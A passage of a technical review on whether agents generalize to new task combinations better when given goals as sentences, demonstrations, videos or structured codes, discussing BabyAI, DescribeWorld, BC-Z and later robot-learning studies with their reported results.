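Imitation's lead over reinforcement learning is a result about training. Neither kind of agent was given a demonstration at test time, so the result doesn't show whether a demonstration would make a better goal than a sentence. The usual BabyAI scores also don't show much about generalization to new combinations, because the test missions come from the same random process as the training missions, much as in SCAN's random split. Most compound instructions in the BossLevel test are probably new as whole sentences, since a million demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of the language. But on a level like GoToLocal, which has only a few dozen different instructions, the agent has trained on nearly all of them. *LISA* (2022) trains on between 0.1% and 10% of the demonstrations and checks how many of 10,000 sampled instructions are absent from training, but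 which instructions are absent is random.

### Studies that hold out combinations on purpose

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI++*, hold out combinations in a description of the surroundings instead of in the goal. The floors have colored tiles with special effects, such as traps that end the attempt. The effect of each color changes between attempts, and a short text lists the current effects. Some pairs of color and effect never occur in training. When the test allowed every pair, success at reaching a red ball fell from 98.6% to 85.5% for a network that uses the text as a whole to adjust its view of the grid. A network that matches individual sentences to individual tiles fell only from 97.5% to 94.2%. This smaller drop resembles the benefit of cross-modal attention on gSCAN, but an agent with no text scored 93.7%, so this level hardly required the description.

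McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Is Feedback All You Need?*, held out combinations within the goals of eight BabyAI levels. No training goal had "yellow box" as the main object or "blue ball" as the object to put something next to. The training data came from an agent that acted at random. Some agents learned with the instruction and others only with automatic feedback, such as praise for reaching the right object. Averaged over several kinds of novelty, the feedback agents completed about 5 percentage points more of the subgoals, even though they received neither feedback nor an instruction during the test. An agent that doesn't know its goal should not beat one that does, so the agents with instructions had probably never learned to use them. If so, the held-out combinations can't explain their failures.

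*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) provides the main test of held-out pairs in BabyAI. The original BabyAI places objects at random and then writes an instruction to fit them, which makes it hard to control what appears in training. The *FOSSIL* version picks the instruction first and builds the scene around it. Training included yellow objects and balls but no yellow balls, and the test goals all involved them. The agents were transformers trained from scratch on images of the grid, with about 12,000 demonstrations per task.

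Agents trained by plain imitation succeeded on 15% to 17% of the test missions. Other agents succeeded on 68% to 72% after learning from a mix of perfect demonstrations and ones with mistakes and corrections, and receiving feedback on their actions as sentences, numerical rewards or both.

I doubt this fourfold gain reflects better compositional generalization. Agents that had never seen anything yellow did almost as well, scoring 67% to 69% with feedback and about 14% without. The paper also repeats several of the yellow-ball scores, identical to the decimal, as results on "in-distribution" missions, meaning familiar combinations. If that label is right, the agents did no worse on the missing pair than on familiar combinations. Otherwise, the size of the drop is unclear. A score of 15% may simply reflect too little training, since even the improved agents of Hui and colleagues reached only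 25% on PutNextLocal with 10,000 demonstrations.

The feedback agents also had help during the test, because the platform flagged each object they picked up as right or wrong. On familiar missions, agents that had learned with feedback sentences alone did very badly when those sentences were missing. But the feedback agents' success barely changed when McCallum and colleagues ended each attempt at the first wrong object, so the agents weren't just guessing until something worked.

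Another result from the same experiments fits better with the SCAN findings about variety. Agents trained on chains of two commands were tested on longer chains. Those that imitated perfect demonstrations succeeded 10% of the time. Adding demonstrations with mistakes and corrections, but no feedback, raised that to 44%.

### Agents with pretrained language models

General-purpose language models can now attempt BabyAI without the hundreds of thousands of demonstrations that the 2018 agents needed. BALROG, a benchmark that tests such models on games, gives them a written list of the objects in view. From this list, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 77.6% progress on five BabyAI tasks. Adding images lowered the scores of nearly all models tested.

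*PriorZero* (2026) combines a 7-billion-parameter language model with a learned model of the environment. It averaged a return of 0.82 over 18 levels, compared with 0.79 for a similar agent without the language model. On SynthLoc, which mixes all four commands with location words, *PriorZero* reached 0.96, while the other agent learned nothing useful. Both agents choose actions such as "go to red ball 1", which spares them much of the step-by-step navigation, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

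Neither evaluation holds out particular combinations. Holding them out would also be harder than in 2018, because a large pretraining corpus almost certainly contains "yellow ball" many times.

### The nearest thing to a matched comparison

No published study appears to have tested BabyAI agents on the same held-out tasks with goals given by sentence and with goals given by demonstration or goal state. Many BabyAI instructions would be hard to convey with a goal state, since a picture of the final grid can't show the order of the steps or that the instruction allowed any door.

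The closest experiment is in *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language* (Weir, Yuan and colleagues, 2022). It uses DescribeWorld, a different grid world with 10,604 crafting, building and walking tasks. The agent watches one demonstration of an unseen task and then has to do the same task on a new map. In a second condition, it gets a correct description of the task instead of a demonstration. These are the results on a random split of the tasks.

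| What the acting part of the agent receives | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| The demonstration, encoded as vectors | 25.2 |
| A sentence the agent generated from the demonstration | 65.1 |
| The correct description | 76.7 |

Completion more than doubled when the agent first described the demonstration in words, although the user had supplied nothing new. The recording must therefore have contained much of the necessary information, which the vector agent failed to use. However, the agents that wrote sentences had two advantages. They had learned from a correct description of every training demonstration, which the vector agent never received. The descriptions were also synthetic and uniform, so the same part of a task always had the same name.

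Much of the remaining gap comes from wrong descriptions. The agent identified the goal exactly in 76% of unseen tasks but in only 1% of the simple walking tasks. It completed 41% of those walking tasks when following its own description and 94% when given the correct one. The demonstrations included detours over every kind of terrain, which may have made the goal hard to identify.

On most of the deliberate splits, every form of goal did badly. In one, agents that had learned to place wooden flooring and to build iron shrines had to place iron flooring. The agent that put demonstrations into words completed 1.3% of these tasks. A version that also wrote itself an instruction for each step completed 8.0% when given the correct task description, and only 15.6% when Weir and colleagues gave it the correct instruction for every step. It often gathered the right materials but then failed to choose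 the two building actions needed to finish. The exception was a split that held out the longest tasks, where the agents that used sentences completed about 60% from demonstrations and the vector agent completed about 6%.

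## Sentences compared with other task codes

In DescribeWorld, agents completed many more tasks when given a sentence than when given vectors that encoded a recording. Two properties could explain such a gain. Sentences are in a human language, so an encoder can draw on what it has learned from other text. They also consist of parts that recur from task to task, though a code without words can have recurring parts too.

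For the grid of ten objects and six containers, a one-hot code, which Jang and colleagues also used as a control for BC-Z, represents each of the 60 tasks as a list of 60 digits, with a 1 at that task's position and 0 everywhere else. If no training task uses position 41, training never adjusts the weights attached to it, and the policy has no learned response to a 1 there. Another code could use 16 digits, ten for the objects and six for the containers, and set two of them to 1 for each task. The code for a new pair then has 1s only at positions that have been 1 in training, just as a sentence for that pair contains only words seen in training.

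The 16-digit code has compositional structure, meaning reusable parts, but no linguistic form. To find out whether the structure or the linguistic form helps, an experiment has to compare sentences with a structured code that has no words, and ideally also with an arbitrary code such as the one-hot list. Such comparisons can explain why sentences might help with new combinations, but they can't show whether telling an agent its goal works better than showing it, because none of these codes is a demonstration or a goal image.

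*Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* keeps the linguistic form and varies the structure, using ten artificial languages that groups of people had invented to describe moving shapes. Some of the languages built their descriptions from reusable parts much more consistently than others, and both people and neural networks benefited from the more structured ones. However, these learners were describing scenes, not carrying out instructions.

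### Pushing objects with the same instructions in four codes

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to push objects around a simulated scene. The standard version has five balls of different colors. At each step the agent chooses one of 40 actions, each of which pushes one ball in one of eight directions. The instructions are worded as questions, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?" The agent succeeds when it pushes the balls into positions that make the answer yes.

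The agents learned by reinforcement learning. An untrained agent rarely earns a reward, so Jiang and colleagues used a method they call hindsight instruction relabeling:

1. The agent makes a push while trying to follow its instruction, and usually fails.
2. A program compares the scene before and after the push and lists every statement that has become true.
3. The training procedure stores the push again under each of those statements, with a reward, as if that statement had been the instruction all along.

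This is the sentence equivalent of using a later frame of a recording as the goal for the earlier frames. Agents trained without it performed much worse.

Each agent's score was the number of instructions, out of 600, that it completed in a 100-step episode. The sentence agent encoded the words with a recurrent network trained together with the policy. Jiang and colleagues then replaced the sentences with other codes for the same instructions.

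One-hot codes did as well as sentences, or better, when there were few codes. When the researchers gave each instruction up to 20 interchangeable one-hot codes, for 12,000 in total, performance deteriorated quickly. The sentence agent improved when paraphrases raised its total to more than 10,000 sentences. The number of distinct meanings stayed at 600, so the one-hot agent struggled because nothing in its codes showed which were synonyms. *ACTRCE* (2019) also found that one-hot goals scale worse than sentences as the number of instructions grows. It also reports an advantage that depends on language itself, which is that agents with pretrained word vectors could follow goals containing words absent from training.

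With a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the order, the agent learned faster at first, then leveled off at about eight instructions per episode. Without word order, an agent can't tell whether to put the red ball behind the blue one or the blue one behind the red.

The most informative control was a vector that kept all the information in a sentence but not its visible parts. Jiang and colleagues made these vectors with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each sentence into a vector and then restore the sentence from it. The autoencoder restored all 600 sentences perfectly, so the vectors had lost no information.

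They tested only the sentences and these lossless vectors on new combinations. In one split, "red" could appear only in the second half of training instructions, but it appeared in the first half of every test instruction. The other split was random, with 70% of the instructions used for training.

| Code | Random split: training | Random split: test | "Red" split: training | "Red" split: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
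| Sentence | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Lossless vector | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| None (random actions) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Sentences helped on the "red" split, which puts a familiar word in a new position, but performance still dropped sharply. The sentence agent kept about 40% of its training score, and the vector agent kept about 10%. Networks tested on SCAN had similar trouble with "around right".

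The vector agent's test score is hard to interpret because the agent learned its training tasks poorly. If it never learned to follow most instructions, its failure on new ones may have little to do with combining parts. The random split is partial evidence against this explanation, since the vector agent was just as weak there but kept 92% of its training score. Still, the 10% figure is very rough. It comes from 20 episodes, and a score of 0.76, with a spread of 0.69, is hard to distinguish from the 0.18 that random actions achieve.

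The two agents differed in how their encoders were trained as well as in how visible the parts were. The sentence encoder could adapt to what the policy needed, while the autoencoder had learned only to reproduce sentences. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder's vectors may be partly compositional too. The experiment is good evidence that information about the parts is of little use to a policy that can't easily extract it. It can't show that the parts have to be words, because no agent received a structured code without words.

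The same paper also roughly compares sentences with goal states. Jiang and colleagues added an upper policy that solves longer tasks, such as arranging four balls around a fifth, by choosing a series of instructions for the sentence agent. Together, the two solved all three longer tasks in the standard version. HIRO, an existing method in which the upper policy instead sets target positions for the objects, made little progress. A set of target positions is similar to a goal image, but HIRO also differs in how it learns, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the goal's form.

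### A structured code that did better than sentences

*Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* (Riveland and Pouget, 2024), a neuroscience paper, includes the missing control. Its networks perform simulated versions of laboratory tests of perception, with 50 tasks in five families. A network receives stimuli at various angles and strengths through two channels representing two senses, and has to respond at the correct angle or withhold its response. In one task it responds toward the stronger of two stimuli, and in the "anti" version toward the weaker one.

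All the networks had the same recurrent design and received a task code of 64 numbers, which came from one of three sources:

- **Arbitrary vectors.** Each task had its own vector, at right angles to all the others, so the code contained no information about how tasks relate.
- **Structured vectors.** The researchers chose ten basic vectors for features such as "respond to the weakest" or "attend only to the first sense", and combined them to describe each task.
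- **Sentences.** Each task had 15 phrasings for training. A pretrained language model encoded the sentence, and a single trained layer reduced the result to 64 numbers.

Each network trained on 45 tasks and then attempted the other five with no practice.

| Task code | Correct on unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Structured vectors | 88 |
| Sentences, large SBERT | 83 |
| Sentences, SBERT | 79 |
| Sentences, large GPT-2 | 68 |
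| Sentences, CLIP | 68 |
| Bag of words | 64 |
| Sentences, GPT-2 | 57 |
| Arbitrary vectors | 39 |

The structured vectors, which contain no language, did best, beating the best sentences by five points. This lead was statistically significant, but it shrank to two points and was no longer significant when Riveland and Pouget trained the last layers of the language model on the tasks. It also disappeared in a harder test that withheld four to six tasks from the same family, where the structured vectors scored 72% and the two SBERT models 71% and 72%. The arbitrary vectors' score of 39% is above chance because some habits, such as waiting for the signal to respond, are useful in every task.

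Compositional structure therefore accounts for most of what sentences achieved here. Structured vectors scored 49 points higher than arbitrary ones without using any words, and the best sentences scored 44 points higher. But the structured vectors relied on knowledge that a robot's user could seldom provide. Riveland and Pouget knew how all 50 tasks were related and built those relations into the vectors, while the sentence networks had to learn them from ordinary instructions. Language may be valuable mainly because people supply structure whenever they describe a task, without first listing its dimensions.

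The scores for the different language models show that a grammatical sentence isn't enough either. GPT-2 did worse than the bag of words, although it had access to word order. SBERT, the best model, had extra training on judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, which encourages it to represent the meaning of whole sentences. Language encoders with no sentence-level pretraining, which learned only from the 45 tasks, also did poorly. The sentence encoder of Jiang and colleagues had no pretraining but did fairly well, perhaps because it learned from hundreds of goals that reused a small vocabulary.

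#### How the structure helps

Riveland and Pouget examined the networks' internal activity on one unseen task, responding to the weaker stimulus in the first sense while ignoring the second. Training had included the "stronger" version for both senses but the "weaker" version only for the second. With structured vectors, the change in activity from "stronger" to "weaker" had the same direction for both senses, and the network got 92% of trials right. The large SBERT network had a similar layout and scored 82%. The network with arbitrary vectors scored 22%, and the one with the large GPT-2, which had no consistent direction for "weaker", scored 6%. Across tasks and models, a measure of this regularity correlated at 0.61 with success on unseen tasks.

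Another test separated the effect of the task code from that of the learned skills. The researchers calculated a code for an unseen task from the codes of related training tasks. For the example above, they took the "weaker, second sense" vector, subtracted "stronger, second sense" and added "stronger, first sense". This raised the arbitrary-vector network's score from 39% to 60%. The network had evidently learned some reusable skills that its ordinary code for a new task didn't activate. The same arithmetic on encoded sentences gave much better results, so training with sentences probably also made the skills easier to recombine.

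Sentences also had a drawback on the thirty tasks whose instructions need an "if" clause. Every network did worse on these tasks, but the drop was larger for most of the sentence networks than for the one with structured vectors. Riveland and Pouget attribute the extra drop to the difficulty of parsing the longer sentences, since the structured vectors involve no grammar.

#### Passing a task from one network to another

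Language is also useful when one agent has to instruct another. Riveland and Pouget had a network learn a task from feedback on its responses, without an instruction, and then describe the task in words. A partner network that had never trained on the task performed it with 78% accuracy using these descriptions. When they instead copied the first network's internal task vector into the partner, accuracy was 28%.

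The two networks had the same design but had learned different internal codes, so a vector that worked in one was of little use in the other. This favors a shared code, such as English. Structured vectors fixed before training might transfer between networks just as well, but this experiment used only networks trained on sentences. English also has the advantage that people already know it.

### How much variety and viewpoint matter

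*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) kept the language nearly constant and varied the agent's experience. The agent moved around a simulated 3D room with a first-person view and learned by reinforcement learning. It practiced finding every object but lifting only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a similar test, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at putting objects on a bed or a tray, although it had only lifted those objects in training.

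Both tests fit the definition of compositional generalization, and the agent used a standard network with no special mechanism for combining parts. The agent's success depended heavily on its experience.

Hill and colleagues found that an agent applied negation to new objects more accurately after practicing it with a wider variety of objects. The room held two objects, and an instruction such as "find not a box" meant going to the one that wasn't a box. The agent learned to find every object, practiced negation with only some of them, and then had to apply "not" to eight others. Accuracy was 40% after practice with 6 objects, 60% with 40 and 78% with 100. Guessing would give 50%, so the agent that practiced with 6 objects tended to go to the object it should have avoided. It had probably learned "not a box" as a name for the other practice objects. The variety added by SCAN's invented verbs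 had a similar effect.

The effect of viewpoint is harder to attribute to language, because every condition used the same instructions. The agent practiced putting three objects on a bed and then had to put seven others there.

| What the agent saw | Success with new objects (%) |
|---|---|
| A grid world from above, in a fixed view | 40 |
| The same grid, in a small view centered on the agent | 60 |
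| A 3D room in first person | 63 |

Centering the view on the agent raised success by 20 points with the same instructions. The small view also hid part of the room, but a larger centered view that showed the whole room gave 64% success, so the hidden areas weren't the cause. Hill and colleagues think an agent can more easily split its experience into reusable pieces when its position in its own view is fixed.

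Being able to move also helped. In a test with new pairs of color and shape, an agent that could approach the objects was right every time. A nearly identical network that had to choose from a single still image was right 80% of the time.

One control compared agents with and without language. A grid contained four objects of one kind and four of another, such as red squares and blue squares, and only one kind earned rewards. Picking up a wrong object ended the attempt. Some agents received the name of the correct kind. The others had to guess, and could continue if their first choice earned a reward. The agents trained on half of the possible pairs of color and shape and were tested on the other half.

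To compare the agents fairly, Hill and colleagues counted only the attempts in which the first choice was correct. The agent without language did somewhat worse on the new pairs, but the gap was similar on the training pairs and became negligible with more training. They conclude that language may not have played a significant role in the generalization they observed.

That conclusion probably holds for recognizing new combinations of color and shape, but it doesn't extend easily to following goals. After one correct choice, the agent only has to find more objects like the one it just collected. It never has to work out a new goal from the parts of a command. The rewarded object is an example of what to look for, so it is closer to a goal image than to a sentence, although the agent found it by guessing instead of being given it.

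### Controls from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have tested structured, wordless codes on robots. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. The policy received three index numbers, which identified the object, container and button, much like the 16-digit code for the grid. These choices give 64 possible tasks, and every training set included each object, container and button at least once.

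When the robot trained on four tasks, which included each part exactly once, it succeeded in 0.83% of attempts at the other tasks. Success rose to 24% with eight training tasks and 82% with 16, although the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Training on a set of 16 tasks that included every pair of parts exactly once gave 78.2% success on the other 48 tasks, about the same as the 78.6% overall success from training on all 64.

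A code with perfectly reusable parts was thus almost useless when each object always went with the same container and button. The robot had the skills it needed but hadn't learned to link them to the separate parts of the code. After training on the four tasks, further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised its success on the other 60 from 0.4% to 54.7%. Those 60 tasks were no longer strictly new by then, but the same number of demonstrations helped a robot that started from scratch much less.

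Wang and colleagues also showed the policy only the part of the code it needed at each stage. This worked well even with sparse training, because the policy couldn't confuse the object number with a button number it didn't see. Dividing the code this finely failed in a task where two objects had to go into different containers, because the correct place for the first object depended on an index that the policy saw only later.

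Coverage also matters beyond robots and index codes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that vision models recognized new combinations better when their training data covered more combinations, but that more data alone did not have this effect. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related point that the compositional nature of language helps agents that receive it but is not enough on its own.

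The choice of task code may hardly matter if training covers enough of the possible tasks. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) compared six codes for the same tasks. Each task was a mathematical function built from up to three of 16 components, and a simple network had to calculate the function's output. The score is R² (1 is perfect prediction) on combinations absent from training.

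| Task code | Score on new combinations |
|---|---|
| List of the components | 1.00 |
| The list after a fixed rotation | 1.00 |
| Language instruction | 1.00 |
| The list after scrambling by a neural network | 0.95 |
| The list after scrambling by another nonlinear rule | 0.98 |
| Worked examples of inputs and outputs | 0.97 |

Language had no advantage over a plain list. The scrambled codes also worked, though some codes needed larger networks. In the networks that succeeded, a simple linear calculation could recover the components from the internal activity, even when it could not recover them from the code, so the networks had reconstructed the components internally. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where tasks combined different rewards.

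This seems to contradict the object-pushing experiment, where the lossless vectors failed even though they also contained everything the agent needed. Training may explain the difference. Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks a constant supply of new examples with correct answers, while the pushing agents had 600 instructions and learned from occasional rewards. Making the parts of a task visible in its code probably matters most when training is too limited for a network to discover them, as it usually is in robotics.

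In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), two networks learned their own code for rules that transform colored grids. The first network received a few examples of a rule and sent eight initially meaningless symbols to the second, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. On new three-step rules, the second network got the whole grid right 19.1% of the time when both networks were trained through the symbols, and 15.8% when the first network learned only from success or failure. With unrestricted vectors in place of symbols, it got 19.2% right. These results depended on training the first network's vision separately.

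The invented messages conveyed rules in new combinations, even though the messages had no obvious parts. A message for a two-step rule contained the symbols for one of its steps in only 2% to 4% of cases, compared with about 1% by chance. Across the experiments that trained the sender by reward, success closely tracked how reliably a message identified its rule. Turning the examples into symbols therefore gave no advantage over vectors, unlike turning demonstrations into sentences in DescribeWorld. The tasks are very different, but one plausible reason is that Capone's networks had no correct descriptions to learn from.

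Capone also found that a test of new combinations can be much easier than it looks. Of 212 two-step rules kept out of the training list, only 6 produced a new transformation. The others matched one from training after a rotation, a reflection or a change of colors.

The worked examples in the studies by Capone and by Redhardt and colleagues are the closest of these codes to a demonstration, because they show the task instead of naming its parts. But they leave out most of what makes a demonstration hard to use, since an input paired with its correct output contains no arm, path or irrelevant objects.

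## BC-Z: a robot instructed by sentences or by human videos

In BC-Z, the same kind of robot received its goal either as a sentence or as videos of people doing the task by hand. On held-out tasks with four or five irrelevant objects on the table, the robot succeeded 32% of the time with sentences and 4% with videos. Most of those tasks were new combinations of familiar objects and actions. However, only the sentence encoder was pretrained, so the gap may have little to do with the form of the goal.

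### A hundred tasks and two sets of objects

Over five months, seven operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer 12 robots through 100 tabletop tasks. They recorded 25,877 episodes, or about 125 hours of robot time. In 11,108 of these, an operator performed the whole task. In the other 14,769, the current policy attempted the task and the operator took over when it was about to fail. Replacing half of the full demonstrations with these corrected attempts, with the number of episodes held constant, raised success on eight training tasks from 23% to 47%.

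People also did the tasks by hand in homes and offices, which produced 18,726 videos. Several webcams filmed each performance, and each view counts as a separate video.

The tasks belong to two families, each with its own set of objects. The 21-task family has few objects but many kinds of movement, such as knocking a bottle over or dragging a bowl in a circle. The 79-task family has more objects but consists mostly of placing and wiping. Its training tasks cover 60 of the 63 possible pairings of nine objects with seven destinations for placing, and 15 of the 16 pairings of four tools with four surfaces for wiping. The four missing pairings, such as "place sponge in tray", became held-out tasks.

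Jang and colleagues built the remaining held-out tasks by mixing the two families. "Place bottle in red bowl" combines a bottle from the 21-task family with a bowl from the 79-task family, and "push purple bowl across the table" applies a movement from the 21-task family to an object from the 79-task family. Objects from the two families never appeared together in training, so these tests present an unfamiliar scene as well as a new command. The paper's text gives the number of held-out tasks as 29, but its results table lists 28, of which 24 mix the families.

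Even the four tasks from within one family were hard. Policies trained on just one of them, with more than 300 demonstrations, never succeeded, probably because the positions, objects and backgrounds varied so much. The robot could do these tasks only by using what it had learned from other tasks.

### How a command reaches the arm

Sentences and videos both become a task embedding z of 512 numbers. The pretrained sentence encoder stays frozen. The video encoder selects 20 frames, arranges them in a four-by-five grid and passes the result through an image network. It learns by minimizing the sum of two quantities:

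−log π(a | s, z_video) + D(z_video, z_sentence)

The behavioral cloning term, −log π, is small when the policy, given the video's embedding, assigns high probability to the recorded action a in state s. The language-regression loss, D, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the video's embedding and that of the sentence for the same task. It trains the encoder to give a video of someone putting grapes in a purple bowl nearly the same embedding as "place grapes in purple bowl".

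Jang and colleagues then computed an embedding for each training task and trained the policy on these fixed embeddings. For a new task, they gave the video-conditioned robot the average embedding of ten human videos and the language-conditioned robot a single sentence.

The embedding influences the robot through a method called FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. The network that processes the camera image produces many feature maps, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. FiLM rescales and shifts each map:

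F′_c = γ_c(z) · F_c + β_c(z)

F_c is the c-th feature map, and γ_c and β_c are numbers that the network calculates from z with a learned linear formula. Both are the same at every position in the map, so a command that mentions a bowl could amplify a map that responds to bowls, wherever the bowl is on the table. Further layers turn the modified maps into the arm's next movement, ten times a second.

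Similar embeddings therefore change the maps in similar ways, which helps with a new command only if the encoder gives it an embedding similar to those of related tasks. Jang and colleagues also had to add random noise to z during training. Without the noise, the policy tended to infer the task from the camera image instead of using the command.

### Where the videos failed

The averages for the two groups of held-out tasks come from the paper's task-by-task results. The held-out tests had four or five distractors (objects irrelevant to the task).

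| Tasks | Success with a sentence (%) | Success with human videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 training tasks, with new videos | 40 | 24 |
| 4 held-out tasks within one family | 47.5 | 19 |
| 24 held-out tasks that mix the families | 29.2 | 2.0 |
| All 28 held-out tasks | 32 | 4 |

When instructed by video, the robot did almost as well on the four held-out tasks within one family as on the training tasks, though four tasks allow only a rough comparison. With either form of instruction, it thus seems to have had little trouble with a new combination when training had covered most of the similar ones. With videos, it failed when it had to mix the families.

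The 2% average for videos on mixed tasks may overstate how well the robot combined the two task families. Its best scores with videos in that group were 17.5% on "pick up bottle" and 12.5% on "pick up pepper", but neither task needs anything from outside the 21-task family, which already includes bottles, peppers and picking things up. On the remaining 22 tasks, the robot averaged 0.8% with videos and about 29% with sentences.

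The robot did better with videos than with sentences on only one of the 28 tasks, "wipe tray with sponge", where it succeeded 28% of the time with videos and 0% with sentences. The sentence evidently wasn't the only cause of the failures, since the robot succeeded 40% of the time with it when the table held only one distractor.

The paper's abstract reports 44% success on 24 unseen tasks, which is higher than any overall average in its results. The figure matches the average for language-conditioned tests with one distractor, excluding the four tasks on which the robot never succeeded. With all 28 tasks included, that average was 38%. The 24 tasks in the abstract's figure are a different set from the 24 that mix the families.

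### How much pretraining explains

Jang and colleagues believe that poor control limited the language-conditioned robot more than poor understanding of commands did. Their main evidence is that the policy's success rate on the training tasks was about the same with sentences (40%) as with a one-hot code that numbers the tasks (42%). This shows that the policy could tell the training sentences apart, but because the comparison covered only training tasks, it can't show whether a new sentence receives a useful embedding.

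The robot's mistakes are better evidence. Given a new sentence, the arm usually moved toward the correct objects but then failed in the last centimeter, by not closing the gripper, not letting go or narrowly missing the target. Removing most of the distractors raised overall success from 32% to only 38%, which also suggests that choosing the wrong object was not the main problem.

The video-conditioned robot had trouble at an earlier stage, identifying the task. An initial version of its encoder, trained without the language-regression loss, sorted videos into two clusters, one for each family. It had learned which objects were on the table rather than what the person was doing with them. Language regression made the embeddings reflect the task more closely, but the encoder had only 100 sentences to learn from. A video of a bottle going into the red bowl shows a combination of objects that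 appears in no training video, while the matching sentence contains only words the text encoder had already learned.

Language regression also limits the comparison, because it trains the video encoder to reproduce the sentence's embedding. The experiment therefore partly measures how well a network can translate a video into a sentence it wasn't trained on. DescribeWorld, where agents more than doubled their success by putting demonstrations into words, had about a hundred times as many tasks.

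Jang and colleagues partly tested the effect of pretraining by replacing their video encoder with one pretrained on a large collection of instructional videos. On seven held-out tasks, the robot averaged 9.3% with the pretrained encoder, 14.4% with the original encoder and 46% with sentences. Pretraining on video was therefore not enough to close the gap between videos and sentences. However, the pretrained encoder gave very similar embeddings to different tasks, perhaps because it grouped videos by background. An encoder that distinguished actions better might have done much better.

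The original video encoder had also benefited indirectly from text pretraining, since its targets came from the sentence encoder. BC-Z doesn't include a sentence encoder trained from scratch on the 100 commands, which would have shown how much language helps without pretraining. Yu and Mooney later re-implemented BC-Z for a comparison in simulation, where a single demonstration did better than a sentence.

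### Better video encoders and broader training

Later policies that follow human videos have stronger encoders and far more varied training data, and they have often matched or beaten language-conditioned policies on unseen tasks overall. It is less clear whether the gap has narrowed for new combinations of familiar parts, because the main tests also introduce new objects, and a video shows what an object looks like instead of only naming it.

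In *Vid2Robot*, Jain, Attarian and colleagues (2024) used a larger video encoder and let the policy relate parts of the video directly to parts of the robot's camera view. They also retrained BC-Z on the same data, about 100,000 robot videos and 10,000 human ones. With human videos as commands, Vid2Robot succeeded 52.8% of the time and BC-Z 30.6%. All nine tasks were in the training set and only the videos were new, so the result should be compared with BC-Z's original 24% on training tasks, not its 4% on held-out ones.

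Jain and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to recombination. The robot watched someone handle one object, such as a Coke can, and then had to repeat the movement with a different object, such as a soft toy. Vid2Robot succeeded 34.2% of the time and BC-Z 17.5%. The robot has to separate the movement from the object in the video, but the video never shows the full combination it has to carry out. Jain and colleagues didn't test a language-conditioned policy, but they found that their version of the language loss added only one or two percentage points on training tasks, so the new encoder depended much less on sentences than BC-Z's did.

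Bharadhwaj, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *Gen2Act*, compared Vid2Robot with RT-1, a language-conditioned policy. Vid2Robot succeeded 38% of the time with new objects of familiar types, and RT-1 18%. With entirely new types of object, the scores were 25% and 0%, and both scored 0% on new types of movement. Gen2Act uses a video-generation model to turn the user's sentence into a video of a person doing the task in the robot's own scene, which the robot follows. The video-generation model therefore has to combine the objects and movements that the sentence describes. Gen2Act scored 58% on new object types and 30% on new movements.

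Some systems from 2026 need only one human video of an unseen task and no further training, as *HOST* (2026) describes. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) gives an extreme example, a policy that had learned only to open a cabinet. On its own, the policy repeated that movement whatever the task, and succeeded in 10% of attempts to place a bottle and none to close the cabinet. With recordings of human hands doing those tasks, it succeeded in 80% of attempts to place the bottle and 30% to close the cabinet, though with only ten attempts per task.

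#### One network that takes either form

*Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern equivalent of BC-Z. Its policy takes either a sentence or a human video and is built on a model that generates video. The policy predicts what the robot's camera should show next and works out the actions from that prediction. Pretraining included 74,200 pairs of human videos and robot recordings covering about 8,600 tasks, compared with 100 tasks for BC-Z. These are the average success rates on seven unseen simulated tasks.

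| Training | Success with a sentence (%) | Success with a human video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 simulated tasks only | 11.0 | 36.4 |
| Pretraining on thousands of tasks as well | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| With that pretraining, but no long-range prediction loss | Not reported separately | 28.6 |

Broad pretraining raised the robot's success rate by 28 percentage points when it was instructed by sentences and by 11 when it was instructed by videos, so the videos' lead shrank from 25 points to about 8. This supports the view that much of the gap in such experiments comes from training rather than the form of the goal.

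After pretraining, videos did better than sentences only when training included an additional loss for long-range prediction. A network can often predict the next moment from the robot's recent movements without using the human video. The additional loss makes it predict further ahead, where the video is more useful. Without this loss, videos did worse than sentences, and the sentence version of the policy was apparently trained without it too.

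Zhou and colleagues used AI models to generate the simulated videos from recordings of the robot doing the tasks, including the unseen ones. The policy never trained on the recordings of the unseen tasks, but each video command was still generated from a recording of the robot succeeding at the task.

On a real robot, the policy learned 30 combinations of object and container and then attempted others. It succeeded in 16 of 30 trials when given human videos, while a different model given sentences succeeded in 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Every test included at least one new object or container, so none tested only a new combination of familiar ones.

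#### The same demonstration as a caption or a video

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave language-conditioned policies a detailed caption of each human demonstration and other policies the video itself. People checked that the captions covered the purpose, the layout and the sequence of movements. On unseen tasks with real robots, the language-conditioned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, succeeded about 4% of the time. Three video-conditioned policies succeeded 19% to 24% of the time after training on 15 tasks, and 25% to 33% after training on 45.

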